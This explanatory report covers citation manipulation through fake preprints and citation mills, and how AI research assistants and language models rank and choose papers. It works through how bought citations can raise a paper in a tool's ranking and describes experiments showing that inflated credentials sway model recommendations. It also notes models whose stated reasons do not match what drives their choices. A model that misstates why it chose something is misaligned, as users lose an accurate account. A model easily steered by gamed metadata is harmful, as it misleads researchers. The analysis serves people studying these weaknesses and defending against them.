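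The researcher who wrote the conference paper denies any involvement in the fake papers and says they suspect an impersonator with the same name. They say they noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed their Google Scholar profile and asked for the papers to be retracted. A second researcher, whom the first fake paper cited often, also denies involvement. This researcher said they never used preprint sites and suggested that SSRN identify the account that uploaded the paper.

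In the ResearchGate network they mapped, Erdoğan and colleagues listed five authors who got between 45% and 81% of their citations on the site from papers with identical reference lists. The true share may be higher for one of the five, because the researchers saw many more suspicious papers that they had not yet collected. From about 2022, the accounts behind the network uploaded several papers a month. Many of the recent ones consisted of loosely connected bullet points or very short paragraphs, in files whose names differed only by a number, like those that Al-Sinani and Mitchell had noticed.

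AI-written papers reach Google Scholar mostly through journals outside the main indexes, rather than through preprint servers. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* covers 139 papers with undeclared ChatGPT text. Of these, 89 came from such journals, 19 were student papers and only 12 were working papers, most of them in preprint databases. The study did not examine whether anyone had written the papers to raise citation counts, but it did find copies on many sites. The 20 papers on health were available at 46 web addresses and the 27 on the environment at 56, with ResearchGate the most common host for both. If one site takes a paper down, Google Scholar may still find it on another.

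### Citations that harm the person cited

Anyone can upload a document that cites anyone else, so a suspicious citation record does not show who created it. A rival could produce the ten documents in the example above as easily as the author could, and they would leave the same pattern in the index. A hiring committee or a journalist might then take that pattern for fraud by the author.

The Granada experiment did something like this to bystanders. Its six documents cited every paper by the research group, including those by co-authors who knew nothing about the test. These co-authors wrote to ask why a stranger was citing them. Some of the people cited lost their profiles for a few days when Google cleaned up. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues complained that Google Scholar gave people no way to mark a citation as false, so at the time a victim could do little but hide the whole profile.

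The denials in the SSRN case are therefore plausible, and the citations alone cannot confirm or refute them, though payment records or details of the accounts that uploaded the papers might. Self-citations are stronger evidence of the beneficiary's involvement because the beneficiary is named on the citing document. But it is also easy to list someone falsely as an author, as happened in the ResearchGate network.

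### Preprints in ordinary science

An index could stop most of this by ignoring preprints, but it would lose much genuine research. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never published it in a journal. Together, the preprints have more than 6,000 citations. In computer science, much of the best work appears on arXiv before or alongside a conference, and researchers in fast-moving areas such as AI would fall behind if they waited for the reviewed version.

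Journals have also come to cite preprints. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, matched about three million preprints from six servers to OpenAlex records, then examined the references in long-established biology and medicine journals. At the peak in 2021, nearly one in five articles cited at least one preprint that had not appeared in a journal within two years of posting. A similar share cited one that did later appear.

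Scientists still favor journal articles over preprints when choosing what to cite. Miura and Sakata also calculated how often journal articles would cite preprints if researchers had no preference and citations matched preprints' share of the literature. The actual rate was 10 to 20 times lower. It had risen steeply since the mid-2010s, but relative to that benchmark it fell by about half between 2021 and 2022.

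Most preprints on the large servers are later published in a journal. Of those posted up to 2022, on average about 70% on arXiv and 79% on bioRxiv, the main server for biology, reached one, but only 29% did on OSF Preprints, which takes work from many fields. A preprint that never reaches a journal may still have passed review at a conference, so the arXiv figure probably understates how much of its computer science has been peer reviewed.

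Readers seem to make up for the lack of review by paying more attention to who wrote a preprint. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (Miura and Sakata, 2025) compared preprint categories with journals of similar age and average citation count. In every field, citations were more concentrated in a few papers among preprints than in the matched journals. Authors whose journal articles were highly cited also had a bigger advantage over average authors in preprints than in journals. This attention to authorship makes it harder for an unknown author's worthless preprint to attract genuine citations. It offers less protection if readers judge an author's standing by an inflated h-index, though the study did not test whether they do.

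Some people who know how easily wide coverage can be abused still defend it. One commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen would rather have free data that people can game than secure data they could not afford. Another argued that counting citations from books and conference proceedings as well as journals better reflects a paper's influence than counting those from journals alone. Liebel, who had just spent weeks on fake citations, told Retraction Watch that the accurate figure for a computer scientist is somewhere between those from Scopus and Google Scholar.

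### How the platforms responded

Google did not respond when Retraction Watch asked about the TechRxiv documents or when *Science* asked about the cat. Richardson told Retraction Watch that the company had known about the problem for ten years and had made clear that it did not intend to fix it. ResearchGate removed Larry's profile about two weeks after his citations appeared. Its chief executive told *Science* that the company had not known that citation mills delete their papers after indexing, and that it would review its procedures. But when Erdoğan and colleagues wrote their 2026 article, the accounts they had studied were still uploading several papers a month.

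SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 papers for plagiarism by the time Retraction Watch asked about them, and it removed the other four afterwards. IEEE received a complaint about the ten TechRxiv documents in December 2024. A year later all ten were still online, and a spokesperson said IEEE was investigating.

arXiv has made the biggest changes. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on 31 October that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Its rules had never guaranteed either type a place, but moderators had accepted good ones at their discretion.

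A review article is a convenient place to plant citations because it needs no experiment and nobody is surprised by a long reference list. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers who bought citations for the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, told Retraction Watch that arXiv introduced the rule because some authors used reviews to inflate their citation counts. arXiv's announcement put more emphasis on the number of papers and the moderators' workload. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, has mentioned both problems. He told Singh (2025) that some of the new submissions were CV padding, including surveys without content and groups of papers that cited each other.

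Ginsparg also explained why moderators struggle to catch them. arXiv's screening was always closer to "career review" than to peer review. A moderator glanced at a paper to see whether its author knew the field, and could recognize bad papers by their clumsy prose and ignorance of earlier work. A language model can now supply fluent prose and a full set of references, so the gaps show only when somebody follows the argument step by step. Moderators skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and have no time to do that.

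arXiv added further restrictions in 2026, as Gault (2026) reports. In January it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Until then, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers. Since 1 October, each person can submit only two papers a month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers had generated almost 9,000 support requests.

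Under a limit of two papers a month, one person would need five months to post ten documents like those that appeared on TechRxiv in two days. But the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. Five people working together could post ten documents in a month if each had an endorsement and the papers passed moderation.

The limit also affects honest researchers, and even rejected submissions count towards it. Avasthi (2026) accepts that arXiv is under real pressure, as submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteers can spare, when a scientist working with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days.

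Authors who cannot post on arXiv can post elsewhere. After the 2025 rule, Stanford Libraries told the university's computer scientists that they could deposit their review and position papers in its repository and get a DOI immediately. This is a legitimate service for genuine work, and many universities run similar repositories. Because OpenAlex collects records from repositories, a paper that arXiv turns away may still reach the databases that AI tools search.

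## Where do citations and indexing enter the ranking of AI research assistants?

A weak document in an open database, or a bought citation to one, changes an AI-written review only if the tool uses that database or that citation count. Either can affect the review at six points. The designers choose an index to search. A first ranking picks perhaps a thousand candidates from it, and reranking cuts these to the few dozen that the language model reads. Some tools also follow references in the papers they find to reach others. Filters and badges affect which papers the user looks at and trusts. The tool may also give the language model a paper's citation count or journal along with its text.

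### The index

Many specialised assistants search the same databases. Tay (2025), in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, names OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar as the main sources for the assistant Consensus, and describes Elicit and Undermind as similar. Ai2's assistant, Asta, searches Semantic Scholar, which Ai2 also owns. A document that gets into either database can therefore reach several tools.

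*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how Semantic Scholar collects documents from more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv and its own web crawler. Software extracts the bibliography from each PDF and matches the entries to known papers by comparing titles and authors, allowing for small differences. The crawler could plausibly pick up documents like those in the Granada and cat experiments, though the experimenters did not test this.

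Keenious, a search tool for students and researchers, starts from OpenAlex and removes retracted works, master's theses, meeting abstracts and several other kinds of document, leaving about 167 million publications. It counts only citations from those publications and warns users that its counts are lower than Google Scholar's. Citations from paper-mill articles still count if the articles haven't been retracted.

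Consensus has a stricter option for medical questions, which limits the search to about 8 million papers and guidelines, including those from 1,000 leading medical journals. That should keep out most nonsense uploaded to ResearchGate. It would be less effective against paper mills if the Barnett team's classifier correctly identified their articles in high-impact cancer journals.

General-purpose agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research mostly don't search a scholarly index. They load web pages much as a person would, according to Tay (2025) in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*. For these agents, whether a web search finds a paper probably matters more than whether the paper is in OpenAlex.

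### How citations can change the order

Suppose a tool scores every paper with the following formula. It is only an illustration, and no real tool is known to use it:

score = relevance + 0.1 × log10(1 + citations)

Relevance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the text matches the question. The logarithm log10 rises by 1 each time the number in brackets grows tenfold, so log10(10) is 1 and log10(100) is 2.

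| Paper | Relevance | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 9 | 0.90 |
| B, before gaming | 0.72 | 9 | 0.82 |
| B, after gaming | 0.72 | 99 | 0.92 |

Ninety extra citations put B first, although its text is still the worse match. B needs only 54 more, because its score passes 0.90 at a total of 63. The citation mill that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with offered 100 citations for $500.

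Designers have good reason to use the logarithm, because citation counts run from zero to tens of thousands, and without it a few famous papers would top every search they loosely matched. But it also gives the most weight to a paper's first citations. The first adds about 70 times as much to the score as the hundredth. Going from 0 to 9 citations adds 0.1, the same as going from 9 to 99 or from 99 to 999.

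This makes obscure papers the easiest to promote. The number of citations they need also depends on how well known the competing papers are. If A had 999 citations, its score would be 1.10, and B would need 6,309 citations to overtake it. Gaming therefore works best on narrow questions, where legitimate papers also have few citations.

B can benefit without ranking first. If the language model reads only the top 20 papers, moving from 21st place to 20th gets B read and pushes another paper out.

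### Semantic Scholar's ranking

Ai2's *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) gives an unusually detailed account of how an academic search engine ranks papers. The engine, which Ai2 rebuilt in 2020, first searched about 190 million papers for matching text and gave highly cited papers a boost. A machine-learning model then reranked the top 1,000 results using 22 pieces of information about each paper and how it matched the query.

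Three of the 22 measures were based on citations: the total count, the count divided by the paper's age, and the number of "key citations". Feldman's team constrained the model so that each measure except age could push the score in only one direction. For citations that direction was presumably upward, so gaining them could never lower a paper's score. Dividing by age makes new papers easier to promote, because 90 extra citations add 45 a year to a two-year-old paper's average but only three a year to a thirty-year-old one's.

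Key citations, which appear to be the ones Kinney and colleagues call "highly influential", are probably harder to fake. They can't come from a paper that shares an author with the cited one, and the citing sentence has to show signs of real use, such as the words "build upon" or a reference to a table. A reference that appears only in the bibliography has no citing sentence, so it should not qualify. However, someone generating fake papers with a language model could easily ask for sentences that do.

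Citations also influenced the reranker's training. The training data recorded which search results people had clicked, and Feldman discarded about a third of it as nonsensical. Feldman kept an example only if it met at least one of five conditions, such as every clicked paper having more citations than every unclicked one. The team then tested the model on 250 real queries. The top results had to match the parts of the query, such as author and year, and be in order of either citations or date. The final model passed 93% of these tests, up from about 70% early in development.

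That score is partly circular, because the test gave higher marks to an order that the designers had already assumed was good. A trial on the live site provided more independent evidence, with users clicking about 8% more often under the new ranking. But clicks show that people found the results attractive, and people choosing from a list of titles may themselves be relying on citation counts.

The most influential of the 22 measures was how much of the query appeared in the paper's title, and fixed rules moved papers containing every word of the query to the top. Someone trying to promote a paper might gain more from choosing its title carefully than from buying citations.

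Ai2 released the reranking model as *s2search*, which needs a citation count for every paper it scores. Anyone with the software could therefore change one paper's citation count and see how that affected the paper's score. Ai2 may have changed the system since 2020.

Citations affect Semantic Scholar less directly through the lists of numbers that represent each paper's meaning. Ai2 trained SPECTER, the model that produces these lists, to give similar numbers to papers that cite each other. But the trained model uses only a paper's title and abstract, so a new citation doesn't change the paper's numbers. Semantic Scholar uses these numbers to recommend papers from the past 60 days, and the recommendation method that Kinney and colleagues describe does not use citation counts.

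### Citations in Consensus and Keenious

Consensus combines a keyword search with a search by meaning and keeps the top 1,500 results. It reranks these by relevance and, in the company's words, "by how strong the research is". It judges strength by citation count, date, and the journal's reputation and impact. A final pass picks the top 20. The language model summarises up to 10 papers in the quickest mode, 20 in the middle mode and 50 in Deep mode.

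An earlier version of Consensus also used the "velocity of citations", according to Elastic, which supplied the search software. It is unclear whether Consensus still does. This measure would benefit customers of citation mills, because bought citations arrive together within weeks.

Tay uses an example from Consensus's Deep mode to show how much the later ranking can matter. Consensus ran 20 searches and found 1,004 papers, then added 43 by following citations. It removed 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract, and 141 more that were not relevant enough. The top 50 of the remaining 573 went into the report. Consensus displays these steps but not how it scored the 573 papers, and Tay asks what would happen if the 51st paper was the one that mattered.

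Tay also doubts that the signals measure strength. Citation counts depend heavily on the field and type of paper, and Tay does not know whether Consensus adjusts for this. Older papers that report an effect often have more citations than newer ones that refute it, so ranking by citations can favour the refuted finding even when nobody has manipulated the counts. Boosting recent papers reduces this problem, but it also raises the ranking of recent papers with bought citations.

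Keenious uses more signals but tries to limit the effect of each. It first ranks papers by how well their titles and abstracts match the query, then makes what it calls a "modest adjustment" for each of several other factors, including citations, date, type of publication and whether a Norwegian register of scholarly journals lists the venue. Keenious says the adjustments change the order of similarly relevant papers without overriding relevance.

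According to *Result Insights*, an older Keenious help page, citations could raise a paper's score by at most 6%, and the boost stopped growing at 100 citations. The first few citations counted most, as in the formula above, but the overall effect was smaller. With the full 6%, paper B's relevance of 0.72 would become 0.763, still below A's 0.80 even if A had no citations. B would have needed a relevance of at least 0.755 to catch up. Gaming can still work under such a cap, but only for papers whose relevance is already close to that of the papers above them.

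Keenious no longer gives the figures, and it has added a second citation signal that compares a paper with others of the same field, year and type. This is fairer to fields where people cite little, but it also means a bought citation can count twice, and a few can lift a paper far above the average where that average is low. If similar papers average two citations, ten bought ones bring an uncited paper to five times the average.

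Tay considers explicit ranking by research quality still fairly rare among newer AI search tools, which often rank purely by similarity of meaning. In such a tool, more citations wouldn't move a paper up the list. A weak paper could still appear in the results because of its text, which its author controls completely.

Undermind is harder to assess. Tay rates its results highly but calls its search process a black box, and reports that some librarians dislike it for that reason. In an early paper, the company modelled how many relevant papers a long search finds, and estimated that the tool has probably seen 80% to 98% of them after evaluating 150 to 300 papers. Tay treats this estimate as a hypothesis that needs testing. If it is right, the initial ranking matters less, because a good paper that starts low on the list still gets evaluated.

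### Google's Scholar Labs

Google launched Scholar Labs, an AI search mode for Google Scholar, on 18 November 2025. According to Google (2025), it breaks a question into topics, searches Scholar for each and picks out the papers that answer the whole question. It then explains how each paper helps, using the full text where it can, a Google spokesperson told infoDOCKET (*ai google scholar say hello to google scholar labs*, 2025). It does not combine the papers into a single answer. Google has since opened it to all logged-in users.

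Scholar Labs shows each result's citation count but offers no way to sort or filter by it. It finds candidate papers by searching Google Scholar, which says its ordinary ranking considers a document's full text, where it was published, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other documents have cited it. Google Scholar does not say how much each factor counts. These factors probably affect which papers Scholar Labs evaluates, even if it then judges each one only on its text. Google's launch announcement for Scholar Labs does not mention citations.

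Tay tested Scholar Labs during its first 24 hours and found limits that make the order of search results important (*Scholar Labs Early Review*). For each question, the tool ran several searches, eleven in one case, and worked down the results until it had found 50 relevant papers or evaluated about 300 results. On one broad question, it found 50 by roughly the 96th result and evaluated nothing ranked lower. On a narrower question, it evaluated all 300 results and found 26 relevant papers.

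Citations could therefore matter on broad questions for a different reason than in the formula. Competing papers have more citations on these questions, but the tool also stops sooner. On a narrow question, a relevant paper is more likely to be among the first 300 without help from citations. Google may have changed these limits since Tay's test, and Tay warned at the time that the conclusions might be wrong.

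### Following references

A tool that follows references can find a paper that its searches missed. Manufactured citations can therefore help a tool find the cited paper, as well as raise the paper's citation count. In Tay's example from Consensus, only 43 of 1,047 papers came from following references.

Asta relies more on citations. It has one function for finding papers and another for summarising the literature. *AstaBench* (2025), which describes Ai2's tests for research agents, reports that the paper-finding function, Paper Finder, follows citations forward and backward. Paper Finder also judges a paper's relevance partly by what citing papers say about it. This is sensible because other researchers may describe a paper's use better than its abstract does, but it gives some influence to anyone who can get a flattering sentence into the database. It is unclear whether Paper Finder also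 uses citation counts to order its results.

Asta's summarising function follows references differently, as *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) explains. Asta turns the question into two queries. One searches about 108 million abstracts by keyword and returns up to 20. The other searches passages of around 500 words from more than 12 million open-access papers and returns up to 256. Asta scores the results by wording and meaning, reranks them with a neural network and keeps the best 50 passages. The language model then picks quotations from these and arranges them into sections.

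None of the scoring steps in that description uses citation counts. Semantic Scholar's keyword search may still favour highly cited papers, as it did in 2020. But in the researchers' tests it supplied at most 19 abstracts per question, compared with about 250 passages, so any such preference would affect only a small part of what Asta considers.

Citations matter at the next step instead. If a quotation mentions another paper, Asta can cite that paper too, using its abstract. Many bought citations wouldn't get a paper into the report this way, because they appear only in the reference list. A mill that wanted to influence Asta would have to mention its customers' papers in sentences worth quoting.

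### What the user and the language model see

Consensus puts labels such as "Highly Cited" on some results. According to a University of Virginia Library guide, the label came with an explanation that a highly cited paper's results are not necessarily more valid. A user in a hurry may remember the label better than the explanation. Another label, "Rigorous Journal", marks journals in the top half of a ranking by SciScore, a tool that checks whether papers report things like randomisation and sample-size calculations. Because this label describes the journal, a weak paper in a good journal can carry it too.

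Consensus also lets users set a minimum number of citations or exclude preprints. A minimum turns the gradual advantage of having more citations into an all-or-nothing one. If a user sets it at 50, the filter keeps a paper with 50 purchased citations and removes a careful new study with 12, however relevant it is. Excluding preprints removes the documents that contain many of the false citations, but those citations can still count toward a published paper's total.

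Sorting by citations has a similar effect. Keenious can reorder up to 1,000 results this way, and Wentworth Institute of Technology's guide *Semantic Scholar* describes the same option in that tool, along with an h-index for each author. Once the user sorts by citations, relevance no longer affects the order of the results, and no logarithm or 6% ceiling limits how far citation counts can raise a paper.

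Labels can also help a careful reader. For certain questions, Consensus displays a chart of how many papers support a yes or no answer, with their average citation counts and the number that used stronger methods. Tay asked whether learning chess improves children's performance at school. Consensus counted seven papers as yes, two as possibly, four as mixed and four as no. None of the seven was a randomised trial or a systematic review, and papers of those types were among the more negative. Tay learned more from the type of study than from the number of papers on each side. However, Consensus assigns the type with a language model, which can make mistakes.

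The language model may also receive citation counts, as in Scopus's AI features. Whether a high count leads the model to treat a paper as more reliable is a separate question from how the paper was retrieved.

### The same question, different references

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also tested how stable Asta's choices are. They asked its summarising function ten questions about research evaluation on 29 October 2025 and repeated them on 2 November on the same computer with the same settings. The reports cited 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second.

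The overlap varied greatly. For a question about schools of thought in research evaluation, 21 of the 22 references from the first round (95.5%) appeared again. For a question about whether open access increases citations, only 13 of 38 did (34.2%). In four cases Asta assigned the question to a slightly different field the second time, which may have changed the search, but references also changed where the field stayed the same. Ten questions on one subject are not enough to tell how often this happens elsewhere, but they are enough to show that one run is not a reliable guide to what Asta will cite.

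In half of the reports, Asta cited more papers than it had listed as relevant during its search. The researchers infer that it uses additional selection steps that users cannot see. Some of the extra papers may come from a step the researchers describe, in which Asta adds papers mentioned in its quotations.

The study gives only limited evidence about whether Asta favours highly cited work. In the first round, 56 references (21%) had more than 100 citations and 28 (11%) had none, and the numbers in the second round were almost the same. A paper therefore doesn't need citations to be included, but the researchers did not compare these references with the relevant papers that Asta left out, so we can't tell whether citations help. For each of the ten questions, they also report the same median citation count in both rounds. That is very unlikely when so many references changed, so it is probably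 a copying error.

Asta's reports draw a good deal on preprint servers. Ai2 publishes data on every publication the summarising function has cited, which came to about 2.1 million by late October 2025. arXiv supplied 53,903 of them, more than any journal, though many of these have probably also passed review at a conference.

The effect of gaming is harder to measure when an assistant's references change between runs. If a paper appears in a report after its author buys citations, it might have appeared without them on another day, so a fair test would need many runs with and without the extra citations. Consensus may be more stable. When Tay repeated searches on it minutes apart, the order changed slightly but the top 10 to 20 papers largely stayed the same.

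Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also point out that researchers may cite the papers an assistant shows them. If the assistant ranks by citations, a paper that reached the results through bought citations could then collect genuine ones, which would keep it there after the author stopped buying them.

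## Do language models themselves favour prestigious and much-cited papers?

A tool's ranking determines which papers a language model reads, but the model then makes its own selection. It might favour well-known papers for two reasons. They appear often in its training text, so it memorises them better. If the tool shows a paper's venue, authors or citation count, these may also influence its selection. Buying a hundred citations probably has little effect on what the model has memorised, but it does change what the tool shows the model.

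### References from memory

In 1968 Robert K. Merton named the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Researchers suspected that language models would strengthen it. In *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals*, Petiska (2023) had ChatGPT write literature reviews in ten branches of environmental science and found that it favoured older, highly cited papers from well-known journals.

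In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine-learning papers with the references removed, and asked it to fill them in without a search tool. The papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their references. About 64% of the references it suggested were to real papers, and the median citation count of these was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. A gap remained after the researchers allowed for year, venue, title length and number of authors. When they repeated the request, GPT-4 still favoured highly cited papers, but the lists overlapped by only 17% on average.

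*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 10,000 papers from the sciences and humanities, using GPT-4o. Fewer than half of the 274,951 references GPT-4o generated matched a real paper. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the 10,000 papers' own references.

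Repetition in the training text is a likely explanation. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Seventeen did not exist, 68 were real but had errors in their details, and 15 were fully correct. Among the real papers, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details more accurately the more citations a paper had (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi found a turning point at around 90 citations and almost perfect recall from about 1,200.

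A citation mill's $500 package of 100 citations would take an uncited paper past the first of these thresholds. But Niimi used the citation count only as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text. Famous papers also appear in blogs, lecture notes and online discussions, so 100 references in obscure documents probably wouldn't have the same effect. The advantage from memory goes mostly to papers with thousands of citations, and that many citations are hard to buy.

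*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to be weak evidence against the idea that language models favour much-cited papers. The researchers asked three models for 50 important papers in each of four fields, and the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on a benchmark list. But the researchers had built the benchmark partly by sorting papers by citation count, so almost any other list would have had a lower average.

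Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models, including GPT-5.1, on 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences. They removed one citing sentence at a time and asked the model to write a replacement with real references. In sentences supporting the cited work, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans cited in support. In sentences that disagreed or contrasted with the cited work, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited papers than humans did. The models also wrote fewer sentences of this second kind (11% to 17% of the total, compared with 19% for humans). Letting GPT-5.1 search the web had almost no effect on this tendency to be less critical.

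Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited those same authors or their direct co-authors in at most 1.6%. A model that suggests references is therefore unlikely to add many self-citations unless asked to.

### An experiment with swapped credentials

An AI research assistant usually picks papers from a list of search results, so the information in that list matters more than the assistant's memory. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether authority signals in such a list change a model's choice. They wrote 250 questions on 25 computer-science topics and matched each question with ten papers: three highly cited, three moderately cited, two little cited and two recent. They gave the model each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation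 count, along with its authors' h-indices and affiliations, and had it recommend one paper.

Each list had three versions, with the same titles, abstracts and order:

- **Authentic:** every paper kept its real metadata.
- **Swapped:** papers of high and low standing exchanged metadata. In one list, a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167 traded places with one from a little-known venue, with 60 citations and a highest h-index of 7.
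- **Inflated:** middling papers received elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations. One went from 22 citations to 110, and its highest h-index from 4 to 77.

Eight models answered every version under three instructions, giving 17,898 usable answers. Swapping the metadata changed the recommendation from the one made with the authentic list in 39.2% of cases, and inflating the metadata changed it in 21.7%. The last column below compares how often a model chose an inflated paper with how often it would have by picking at random.

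| Model | Changed after swapping | Changed after inflation | Inflated papers chosen, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
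| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

The first three are commercial models, and the other five are small enough to run on one computer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model that the researchers tested separately, changed its choice in 37.6% of cases after swapping, about as often as the small open models. Capability therefore seems to matter more than whether a company keeps the model private. The rate also varied by topic, from 15.7% for attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation.

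DeepSeek-R1's figures may be too high. The researchers' software took the first number from 1 to 10 in each answer as the recommendation. But DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before making its recommendation, so the first paper it mentions may not be the one it chooses.

### How much of the change was chance?

Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations. Jinadu and colleagues used each model's default settings, which keep this randomness. They don't report, in the article or its appendices, how often a model's recommendation changed when the prompt stayed the same. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the changes came from the metadata.

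The published results do allow a rough lower limit. Randomness changes individual choices, but over thousands of them it shouldn't change how often the models choose each kind of paper. The table groups papers by their real standing, whatever metadata they carried:

| | High | Middle | Low | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of choices, authentic | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
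| Share of choices, swapped | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of choices, inflated | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Swapping lowered the share of high-standing papers by 19.6 points. With almost 6,000 choices per version, that drop is far too large to be chance, so the metadata must have changed at least about a fifth of the recommendations, or about half of the 39.2%. For inflation, the same calculation gives only 3 points out of 21.7. The rest could be randomness, or real effects that cancelled out.

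Gaming is more like inflation than swapping, because people who buy citations can improve their own paper's record but don't change the records of the good papers on the list. The smaller effect, from inflation, is therefore more relevant.

Overall, the models chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. Chance is a poor comparison, though, because the models chose middling papers less often than that even when the metadata was authentic. These papers made up 30% of the candidates but only 20.8% of the choices, about 0.7 times chance. Inflation raised their share of the choices to 22.8%, an increase of about a tenth. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose inflated papers less often than chance, but may still have chosen them more often than they would have with the real metadata.

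The figures for inflation also don't fit the article's description of it. The article describes one inflated paper per list, but with ten papers per list, a chance rate of 25.6% implies two or three. If all the inflated papers were middling ones, the models could not have chosen them 27.1% of the time, because they chose middling papers only 22.8% of the time.

Prestige still had some effect. When a model changed its choice after inflation, it moved to a paper with a higher overall authority score 68.2% of the time. After swapping, only 40.9% of changes were to a higher-scoring paper, which the researchers attributed to the swap scrambling the whole list.

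The three leading commercial models ran without extended reasoning, and all three companies have since released newer models. Reasoning might help a model weigh the abstracts more carefully, but the researchers did not test this. They also gave the models only abstracts, and expect that full texts could reduce the effect.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Of the three instructions, the neutral one was to choose the paper that best addressed the question. The mild one was to ignore author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one was to ignore venues as well and judge only by the abstract.

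| Instruction | Answers mentioning authority | Changed after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by about three-quarters but cut changes by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap", and it is a good reason not to trust a model's explanation of why it picked a paper. But randomness probably makes the gap look wider than it is, because an instruction to ignore prestige can't remove random changes. If, for illustration, 20 points of each change rate were random, the part due to metadata would fall from 24.2 to 11.4 points, or by about half.

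Randomness may also explain why the instructions barely affected the inflated lists, where the rate of change fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%. The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't help models resist inflated credentials. But if most of those changes were random, the instructions had little bias to remove.

The mild instruction seemed to backfire for the three leading commercial models, raising the rate at which their choices changed after swapping by 3.9 points on average. The increase was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the three models. The mild instruction didn't mention the venue, so a model that followed it could have relied on the venue more. Under the strong instruction, the published rates imply that 19% to 21% of these models' choices still changed. That could reflect a persistent preference for prestige or just how often these models' choices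 vary anyway.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) found that telling models to disregard the source of a news story mostly failed. Song, Park and colleagues (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026) had more success with a prompt that countered models' preconceptions about particular websites. Giving the model information that was missing from a search result also helped, which suggests that models use the source partly as a substitute for missing information about an item.

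### Hiding the metadata

A tool could also leave authority signals out of the model's input. Bought citations then couldn't directly influence the model's choice, though they might still have helped a paper get onto the list it chooses from. But models concentrate on a few papers even without these signals.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, each with between 50 and 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts, hid the venues and citation counts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones and shuffled the years. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and position papers, each citing at most ten papers from a random set of 30. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the models' citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from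 random choice. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in its sets about 30 times.

The models largely favoured the same papers, even across companies, and favoured papers on core methods over papers on applications. Combining models therefore did little to reduce the excess concentration, and the best mixture kept more than half of it. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when it repeated the task with reworded titles and abstracts, so it was responding to the content and not to familiar phrases.

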